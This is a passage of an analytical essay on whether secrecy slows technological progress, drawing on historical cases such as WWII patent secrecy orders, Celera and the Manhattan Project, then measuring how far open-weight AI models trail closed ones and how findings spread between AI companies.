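"How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation: Bell Labs and the 1956 Consent Decree" found that after an antitrust settlement made Bell license its patents, innovation building on them increased in other industries but not in telecommunications. Bell still bought nearly all its telephone equipment from its own manufacturing arm, so a rival with a better switch had almost nobody to sell it to. The settlement largely kept Bell out of other industries, so newcomers there didn't have to compete with it. Access to the patents therefore helped most where people could also sell what they made with them. A small AI company that learns OpenAI's methods may likewise gain little if it cannot get the chips to apply them or find paying customers.

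### What happened under real secrecy

During the Second World War, the US patent office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publication might help the enemy. It issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one application in 25. An inventor who received one could offer the invention to the government but could not patent it, and risked two years in prison for disclosing it.

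In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used these orders to study the effects of secrecy. Patents that had been secret later collected more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Because officials had picked out important inventions, this simple comparison would misleadingly suggest that secrecy helps ideas spread.

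Gross instead compared secret inventions with one another. The government lifted most of the remaining secrecy orders on one day in November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have spent five years in secrecy and one from 1945 only a few months. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which reports an early draft of his paper, says that secret patents filed in 1945 were cited 15% more than those filed in 1940. In the 2022 version, Gross found this gap in citations among companies that had no part in the government's wartime research, and he attributed it to a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

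That loss is smaller than the one Williams found, even though this closure was longer and much stricter, but the two measures are different. Patent examiners, not inventors, chose most of the citations in this period. They cited earlier inventions that resembled the new one, whether or not its inventor knew of them. If two companies found the same thing independently, the second patent could still cite the first, and the citation count would not show the wasted work.

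The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions secret during the war. Gross looked for new technical words in the titles of secret patents and found that they rarely appeared in other patents and publications until the war ended. He also searched the product catalogues of DuPont, which received more secrecy orders than any other chemical company. About 10% of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had not reviewed appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer clear.

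AI companies' secrets are likely to leak faster than wartime ones, because prison sentences for stealing trade secrets are rare in the United States and people who change jobs may lawfully take their general knowledge and skill with them. But a wartime secrecy order also stopped the inventor from selling the invention, while an AI company can keep its method secret and still sell what the method produces.

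### Whether anyone would have made the discovery without the profit

These measures of follow-on research all start with an existing finding, so they leave out the main benefit claimed for closed development, the research that exclusive profit pays for. There is less historical evidence about this benefit, but there is some.

Celera is the best example for people who argue that proprietary development speeds up progress. The public Human Genome Project had planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced its own plan to sequence the genome, the public project moved its deadline to 2003 and promised an early draft. Many observers credited Celera with the change, but Williams did not test whether they were right.

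If Celera's entry led the public project to speed up, the gain could easily have been larger than the loss. Celera's genes made up only 6% of all human genes, so a 20 to 30% drop in follow-on research on them reduced research on human genes as a whole by less than 2%. Over the nine years Williams studied, that is a loss of roughly two months of work at most. Celera's entry would have made up for this by bringing all gene research forward by more than two months. Some genes were already public by 1998 and had nothing to gain, so the break-even point is somewhat higher, but it is still well short of the two years by which the public project shortened its schedule.

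It is hard to know how much of those two years to credit to Celera. Sequencing machines were improving quickly, and Celera's parent company also sold them to the public laboratories. Celera used the public project's data to assemble its own draft. The episode is good evidence that a closed company can push an open project to move faster, but much weaker evidence that closed companies alone would have sequenced the genome as quickly.

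Gross's study also offers some support for the profit motive. Companies were less likely to patent in an area if a large share of their wartime patent applications there had been ordered into secrecy, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large companies would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. It seems that inventors who could neither sell nor patent their work moved on to something else. A rule that made AI companies publish their methods would weaken the incentive to invent much less, since they could still sell access to their models.

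### Steam engines without secrets

Cornish engineers kept improving steam engines without exclusive rights. Tin and copper mines in Cornwall used the engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive because it had to come by sea from Wales. Until 1800 James Watt's patent covered the best engines, and his firm charged mine owners a third of what these engines saved them in coal compared with an older design.

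According to the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, the mine owners stopped paying when the patent expired, and for about a decade they did little to improve their engines. In 1811 a group of them asked Joel Lean, a mine manager, to inspect their engines and publish a monthly report on each one. The reports described each engine's design and its "duty", the amount of water it raised for each bushel of coal. Engineers could now see which changes worked, and few of them sought patents. By the early 1840s the average engine in the reports did roughly three times as much work per bushel as when the reports began.

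In 1811 people began to share their results, including the performance of engines that did badly. An engineer could then look at twenty engines instead of testing each idea on his own. The expiry of the patent alone had not been enough to speed up progress.

The participants also had reasons to share that did not depend on exclusive rights. Many investors owned shares in several mines, so an improvement at one could save them money at another. Engineers moved between mines and used the reports to advertise their skill. Bostrom lists similar rewards for companies that publish: owning something that becomes more valuable when an idea spreads, and earning a reputation.

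Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing, because there is no comparison case in which Cornish engineers kept their results to themselves. High coal prices gave the mine owners an unusually strong reason to save fuel, and the engineer Richard Trevithick had shown the advantages of high-pressure steam at about the time the reports began. A new engine was also cheap to test, because the mine needed a pump anyway. To share in the same way, AI companies would have to publish the results of experiments that can cost many millions of dollars and bring in no money themselves.

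### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of rapid progress in secret. The US Army took charge of it in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran the factories that produced the bomb material.

Nuclear weapons development began with a great deal of published physics. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported evidence that uranium atoms could split. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon published an explanation, and that spring several teams reported that the split released further neutrons, which made a chain reaction possible. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a detailed theory later that year. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper that uses nuclear secrecy as a precedent for AI, Mark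 and Scher (2025) write that the basic science had been freely available and that building a weapon mainly required infrastructure.

In February 1940, before the army was involved, physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding some of their own papers so that Germany could not use them. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Mark and Scher quote a historian of nuclear classification who thinks the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. Graphite alone probably did not decide the outcome, because Germany also put far less money and labour into the work, but this is an unusually clear case of one team losing time because another withheld a finding.

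Secret research can produce new science as well as engineering. Chemists in California identified plutonium in early 1941 but did not publish until after the war, and one of the two atomic bombs used against Japan was made with plutonium. But the chemists built on methods and findings that others had published only months or years before, and British scientists had shared their own secret results with the Americans.

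The project's leaders disagreed about how much to keep secret from their own staff. General Leslie Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, while Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, held weekly meetings where scientists discussed one another's problems. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a group of young technicians there who did calculations without knowing what they were for. By his account, they had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, partly because they invented better ways of working. If Feynman remembered correctly, secrecy had slowed this group by far more than the 10% in Aschenbrenner's example.

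Secrecy did not prevent rapid progress in the Manhattan Project, where the basic science was already public and the government would pay almost any price. This doesn't show that secrecy made the work faster. The money came from a government at war, not from profits that secrecy protected, and an open project with the same budget might have finished sooner, though it would also have helped Germany.

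### What carries over to AI

The 20 to 30% loss in the Celera study is the closest we have to a usable number for AI. Suppose closed development slows the whole field by a quarter. The research effort needed to make up for this depends on λ, the growth model's measure of how much extra researchers help. The field would need about 1.8 times as much effort if λ is 0.5, but only a third more if λ is 1. Closed AI companies might well attract that much extra money, so a loss of this size would not rule out the possibility that they keep pace.

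But that number may not apply to AI. Williams warns that researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on some of the 94% of genes that Celera never controlled, in which case research as a whole fell by less than a quarter. If every leading AI company hides its methods, outsiders have fewer good alternatives, and the loss could be larger than the one Williams measured. Gross's study of secrecy orders has the same limitation, since about 96% of patent applications were not subject to them, and none of these studies covers a field in which everyone was closed.

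Rediscovery may also be easier in AI. Only a few organisations could have sequenced thousands of genes again, and the public project took up to two years to do it. A rival AI company with plenty of chips can repeat many small experiments in days, especially if it knows from a new product that some improvement is possible. A finding that appears only in very large training runs would be much harder to repeat.

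Openness may help less at the frontier than the mouse and Bell studies suggest. Much of the gain in both came from newcomers, who needed only a laboratory or a workshop to use what they had learned. A graduate student can test a new training method on a small model, but she can't use it to train a frontier one. Publication would still help her research, some of which would reach the large companies. But the direct benefit for frontier models would go mostly to the few organisations with enough computing power, so the number of companies at the frontier matters more than the number of people who can read the paper.

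The answer also depends heavily on whether AI still needs major new ideas. By 1942 the Manhattan Project's physicists knew roughly what they had to build, and most of the remaining work was expensive engineering. If AI is in a similar position, with the main ideas already public and mostly computing power still needed, the project's example suggests that one rich, closed organisation could finish the job. If AI still needs several ideas as important as the transformer, which Google published, the better comparison is physics before 1940, when researchers in several countries printed their results within weeks and built on one another's work.

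## How far open AI models trail closed ones

The same tests can be run on AI models with published weights and on those with secret weights, so the gap between them is easier to measure than in most of those earlier cases. By most recent measures, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones. But companies develop most open-weight models in private, so this gap is weaker evidence about open collaboration than it seems.

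### How a test score becomes a lag in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models. The best models soon get nearly all the tasks right, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks.

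The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an a of 0.15. A model at 150 would score about 18% and a model at 158 about 43%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 140, the same two models would score 82% and 94%.

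Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. But if one model has scores on the first and second, and another has scores on the second and third, their results on the second link all three benchmarks. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

The size of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary, because the scale is set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. A lag in months largely avoids this problem because it depends on which model scores higher, not by how much, though it still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

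### What the measurements show

Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months and 7 points. The 90% uncertainty range for the lag in months was 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied considerably over time. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for several weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

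In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points so far that year. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag from the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Epoch describes this as slightly larger than before, but a half-month increase is too small to show a trend, especially since the method also changed.

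The four-month estimate also relies on a lenient test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting point. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 more than eight months earlier, but Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, had come out only five months earlier. Epoch measures the lag from when closed models move clearly ahead of a level, not from when one of them first reaches it, which makes the lag shorter.

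Others have used different tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For each new top-scoring open model, yaroslavvb found the earliest closed model that had scored at least as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared models on cybersecurity tasks, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, also covers cybersecurity.

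| Test | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | Around mid-2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Around mid-2026 | 8–10 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
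| UK cybersecurity tasks (Semafor) | Summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| ECI for cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

An open model that is months behind closed ones can still be useful. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had earned Anthropic its revenue, but said that nobody had used the earlier open model DeepSeek-R1 for work of real economic value.

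### Why the measurements differ

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ most between public and private benchmarks. Developers can read the questions in a public benchmark and train a model on similar ones, and the questions themselves may accidentally end up in the training data. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, where the questions are hidden, which suggests that their developers rely more than closed developers on training for known tests. The lag on everyday work could be longer still, because closed companies have more paying customers and can learn from their use what to improve.

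The figures from private benchmarks have faults too. Some of the benchmarks are only partly private. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. The figure from yaroslavvb is for the day a new open leader appears, when the lag is shortest, and the lag then grows until the next open leader. On the same index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and had caught up with a closed model from March, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

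Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing. On both the public and the private benchmarks above, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and then shrank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026 and concluded that open models were falling further behind, as Aschenbrenner had predicted.

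Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the Center's nine benchmarks account for the large gap it measured. One was private, one used a different scoring method from the public ranking, and the Center had run only part of the third. They write that the gap on the ECI has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1. They also think standard tests understate what both open and closed models can do, because the tests leave out the programming tools the models learned to use in training. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand thinks it is.

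These figures exclude unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that leading closed companies do not always release their best models, for safety or competitive reasons. If a company's own researchers use a model three months before customers get anything as good, a public lag of four months means that open models trail the company's best model by seven. An intelligence explosion would probably start with an unreleased model, so the lag behind unreleased models matters more for a singularity than the public lag.

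### What it cost to match GPT-5

Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's previous model, came out almost six months after GPT-5, and Epoch AI gives the two nearly the same score:

| Model | Release | ECI, with its uncertainty range | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | about 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | about 5.8 × 10^24 |

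Moonshot therefore seems to have come within two points of GPT-5 with about one eleventh of the computing. Epoch labels the figure for GPT-5's computing speculative. If it is three times too high, Moonshot used about a quarter as much as OpenAI, and if it is three times too low, about a thirty-fourth.

Algorithms improved between the two releases, so Moonshot would have saved something just by starting later. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 3.2-fold a year, that saving is a factor of about 1.7, which leaves a factor of between six and seven unexplained. Ho and colleagues' estimates of these efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, so the later start may explain more of the difference.

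A developer that follows probably needs fewer resources than one that leads. It knows that the result is possible, can read published research, and can use distillation to learn from a leader's model. It can also avoid some of the leader's failed experiments. The table's figures cover only the finished model's training, not those experiments, so the full saving could be larger than elevenfold.

But Moonshot can't have saved all of this by copying GPT-5. Two weeks before GPT-5 came out, Alibaba released an open-weight version of Qwen3 that took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations and scores 145.8. Closed companies also differ widely. By another speculative estimate, xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scores slightly lower. Comparing two models therefore can't show how much of the saving came from openness.

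The gap is also little guide to what Moonshot would have to spend to take the lead. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had already scored above 153, and nine days later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 155. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Most of the best recent open-weight models are Chinese. If the American companies stopped, the Chinese companies would have to find and pay for the next advance themselves, and nobody knows how much longer that would take.

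### How companies make open-weight models

Developers usually build an open-weight model in much the same way as a closed one. In pre-training, they train a new network on an enormous amount of text. In post-training, they refine the model with example answers and people's ratings. They then put the weights online, usually on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Outsiders can adapt the model to their own language or shrink it to run on cheaper computers.

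Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* and found that most outsiders join after a model's release. Before release, many organisations keep their training methods from competitors. A developer at Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its own data and code, said people treat this part of the work as "a very closely guarded secret". Informal chats were easy to arrange, but formal collaboration was much harder.

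This secrecy causes open projects to duplicate each other's work too. DeepSeek built a large collection of mathematical text for one of its models but released the model without it. Hugging Face's researchers then had to build a similar collection, which they published.

Some of the obstacles are unrelated to secrecy. A developer from SpeakLeash, a Polish project, told Linåker and colleagues that involving 300 people in training would be inefficient, much as Brooks would have predicted. The interviews mostly cover successful, well-known projects. Their developers had some reason to describe the work as collaborative, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated how closed it is.

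Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, compared about 1.4 million open-source software projects with about 1.4 million open models. The average software project had 1,464 recorded changes, and the average model had fewer than 11. A few very large projects inflate the software average, but the typical software project had 24 changes and the typical model had two. Among models published by organisations, about 1% of the people who made changes came from outside both the publisher and Hugging Face. In an earlier study of software projects owned by companies, outsiders made 57% of the changes.

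The developers they interviewed explained why Raymond's method works badly for AI models. A programmer can correct one line of a program and show others exactly what changed, but a model's billions of weights depend on one another, so no one can hand different layers to different teams. Testing an improvement may also mean training the model again, which few volunteers can afford.

Ye and Zhou's count leaves out some collaboration. Someone who improves an open model normally publishes the result as a new model instead of changing the original, and programmers improve the shared training software elsewhere. People also discuss the models freely, and only 9% of participants belonged to the publishing organisation. But participants mostly asked how to use a model or compared its performance, while people discussing software mostly reported faults and suggested improvements.

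BigScience was one of a few projects that were open from the start. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries worked on its language model, BLOOM, using time on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM came out in July 2022 and took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations to train, only slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years before. Kimi K2.5 took almost 16 times as many as BLOOM. BigScience shows that a large open collaboration can train a large model, but it never had the computing power to test whether one could lead the field.

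The best open-weight models are therefore a poor test of open collaboration. They mostly show how well a company can do by working in private, learning from others and then releasing the weights. Releasing the weights is still more open than withholding them, especially when the company also describes its methods, as DeepSeek does.

### Companies that switch

Some companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. For years OpenAI opposed publishing its leading models, but in August 2025 it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss. The larger one scores 140.8 on the ECI, about 9 points below GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later. Google likewise publishes its Gemma models and keeps its stronger Gemini models closed.

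Meta moved its strongest models from open to closed. It published the weights of its Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more users would help make Llama better. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1, without publishing its weights. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but outsiders can use Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through Alibaba's servers.

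One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees said that start-ups are unlikely to give models away because they have nothing else to sell, while large companies can earn money from other services. Moonshot and DeepSeek have been exceptions so far. A company may also publish its weights to win users while it is behind and stop once it has a model worth protecting.

Companies' decisions about whether to publish weights directly affect the measured lag. If Muse Spark's weights had been public, the best open score would have been 3.5 points higher than Kimi K2.6's, without anyone learning a better method. The lag would grow if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, even if open research continued.

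### What the lag says about keeping pace

The lag hardly matters to the weakest claim, that closed development will reach a singularity eventually. Closed companies haven't stalled so far. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rises from 126 for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. But other organisations were still publishing throughout that period.

The lag is good evidence that closed companies can stay ahead of open rivals, as they have since at least 2023, apart from those weeks in 2024. Their lead is short, though, and if it stays at a similar number of months, the two sides are moving at about the same speed. If progress became twice as fast and open developers remained four months behind, the capability gap would also double.

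The lag between open and closed models can't show whether closed development will reach a singularity as soon as open development would. Open developers learn from closed ones, so anything that slows closed developers is likely to slow open ones too.

In the growth model, how much secrecy slowed progress depended mainly on how many findings leaked. Followers could hardly catch up within months if most of the important findings stayed secret and were hard to rediscover, so a short lag suggests that secrecy slows the field less than its critics fear. It also suggests that secrecy protects a company's advantage for only a few months, which weakens the argument that companies need secrecy to pay for their research.

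## How research findings pass between closed AI companies

Companies behind the leader may keep up because findings leak out of closed companies or because they soon make the same findings themselves. The difference matters because a leaked finding costs little to acquire, while rediscovering it may cost nearly as much as the original research.

### How much companies still publish

Until about 2020, the leading companies published most of what a rival needed. Google's researchers released code for the transformer along with their paper, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training text and the computing used to train it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all three, citing competition and safety. Around that time, a speaker on ChinaTalk described frontier work as "closed-door research now" and thought the gap between closed and open models was widening,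 but an open-weight model briefly caught up with the closed ones in the summer of 2024.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tightened its publishing rules too. It holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management blocks some papers, including those with sensitive information about the Gemini models. Some of these restrictions protect Google's image more than its inventions. Researchers also complained that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did badly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s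 DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised that outside safety evaluators could publish their findings independently. Both then sought significant control over those publications for fear that they would reveal trade secrets, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One proposal would bar evaluators working inside one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential details, not approve whole reports.

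Yet published AI research has become easier to reproduce. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

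Outsiders can now check more of what AI companies publish, but the companies may also be publishing less of what they know. These results can't settle that, because a study of published papers can't count the findings that companies never submit. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, but the total number of papers grew tenfold over the decade, so companies aren't necessarily publishing fewer. Industry papers tend to be better documented than academic ones, perhaps because, as Coakley and colleagues suggest, companies now publish mostly what no longer gives them an advantage.

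### Papers, and the case of the transformer

Google's researchers published the transformer design in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design, and Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek also built on the transformer. Google had given its rivals the basis for products that later threatened its own, as Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts.

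Google benefited in turn from OpenAI's research. In January 2020 OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with more weights, text and computing. In March 2022 Google's DeepMind published experiments showing that developers, guided partly by those measurements, had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's new model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat an older DeepMind model with 280 billion that had taken about the same computing to train. Every developer could then use this finding to avoid the same expensive mistake.

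Nobody knows how long others would have taken to invent the transformer if Google had kept it secret. Its central idea, a mechanism called attention that lets a network weigh how relevant words are to one another, had been public since 2014, when researchers used it for translation. Another group might well have invented it within a few years, but even a two-year delay would have been long in this field, since OpenAI built GPT within a year of Google's paper.

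### Staff who change employer

People who move between companies bring what they have learned, including which experiments failed. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several to found AI companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. California, where most of the leading American companies are, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in August that high-profile employees were leaving Google DeepMind, which had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic.

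Companies can punish people who take documents or reveal secrets. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report. But the same summary describes researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and great power over their employers, and a company can't easily stop such people from leaving.

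Hiring researchers from rival companies helps followers less than it might seem to. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that researchers move in both directions and that the richest companies can pay the most. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Academics who join the large American companies also bring knowledge from open research into closed companies.

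### Products, and the first reasoning models

A company can learn from a rival's product that something works before learning how it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a fairly clean test of how much outsiders can learn from a partial description. DeepMind showed the system in late 2020 but at first only outlined its design. A small academic team used the outline to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, and published it about seven months later, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The outline was enough to get close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the missing details still made a difference.

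Reasoning models spread in much the same way. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of them. The company published charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets rewarded for success, and with more time to think. It kept the training details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

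DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement, it published the weights of R1 and a paper on its method. The core method was simple. DeepSeek took a language model it had already trained, gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. The model learned to reason at greater length without first seeing worked examples. For the final version, DeepSeek added some examples, mainly to make the reasoning readable.

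Other companies were also close behind OpenAI. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Moonshot described a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its true lead longer than the gaps between these dates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that giving models more computing power to work through intermediate steps had improved AI systems considerably over the past year.

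So rivals matched a secret method in a few months, while OpenAI took a year to build on the transformer, which Google had published in full. This comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes no difference, because by 2024 many more companies had the money and staff to follow a promising lead, and they could add reasoning to models they already had. OpenAI had also told them which approach was worth their computing power, and that may have been the most valuable part of the secret.

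### What distillation can and cannot pass on

Distillation passes on abilities but not the methods behind them. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, using R1 to write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and then training smaller models on them. Epoch AI gives the results for four of these, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Weights used at a time | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Easier competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
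|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept most of R1's ability, although R1 is much larger, with 671 billion weights in total. The smallest did well only on the easier mathematics. Its 33.8% on the science test is not far above the 25% it would get by guessing, since each question offers four answers. Judging distillation by the easier mathematics alone would greatly overstate its power. The Qwen models could also do some mathematics before they were trained on R1's examples, so their scores are not due entirely to distillation.

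Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

Outsiders don't know how much any of this helped. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. One clue is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so a factor of six is more of an upper limit. Some people look for words and phrases that two models both overuse, but this overlap doesn't measure how much one developer gained from the other's model.

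The investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, thinks distillation matters less than the accusations might suggest. It says Chinese companies have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation mainly shortens the last and most expensive part of catching up. Epoch AI says companies still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build good reasoning models.

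Distillation can therefore explain part of the short lag between open and closed models, but it does much less to speed up the field as a whole. A company can get closer to the frontier by training on a better model's answers, but it needs a new method, better data or more computing power to move beyond it.

### How the routes add up

A company may also make a finding independently, because its researchers read the same papers as everyone else and run into the same problems. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines this with the other routes in a model of how long it takes someone to obtain a substitute for an AI model that its developer withholds. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding and none depends on another, their rates add up:

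average wait = 1/(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

where r₁ is the rate of the first route, and so on.

The same formula can illustrate how a finding spreads. Suppose a rival has five routes to it (papers, new staff, products, distillation and its own research), and each alone would take two and a half years on average. Each route then has a rate of 0.4 a year, the rates add up to 2 a year, and the average wait is six months. If the company that made the finding stops publishing papers, the wait grows only to seven and a half months. If only the rival's own research remains, the wait is two and a half years.

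Real routes differ in speed and are not independent. A company that doesn't release its best model closes two of them at once, since rivals can neither distil the model nor learn from it what is possible. In the example, that alone lengthens the wait from six months to ten. Withholding models may become common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that some employees consider their companies' unreleased models too dangerous to release.

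### Why the lead changes so often

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year, but the 17 new leading models that Epoch AI counted between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. One might expect longer leads if closed companies rarely learned from one another.

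That wording exaggerates the competition, because the new leading model often came from the company that was already ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. By Epoch AI's scores as of June 2026, OpenAI's models also led throughout the year from June 2025, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

Even so, OpenAI's lead was small. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 Pro's score eight weeks after that model's release, and GPT-5.4 Pro's after twelve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at its release in June 2026, as ProPakistani reported, but 0.3 points behind after a later recalculation. Several companies are clearly close together, whichever is ahead.

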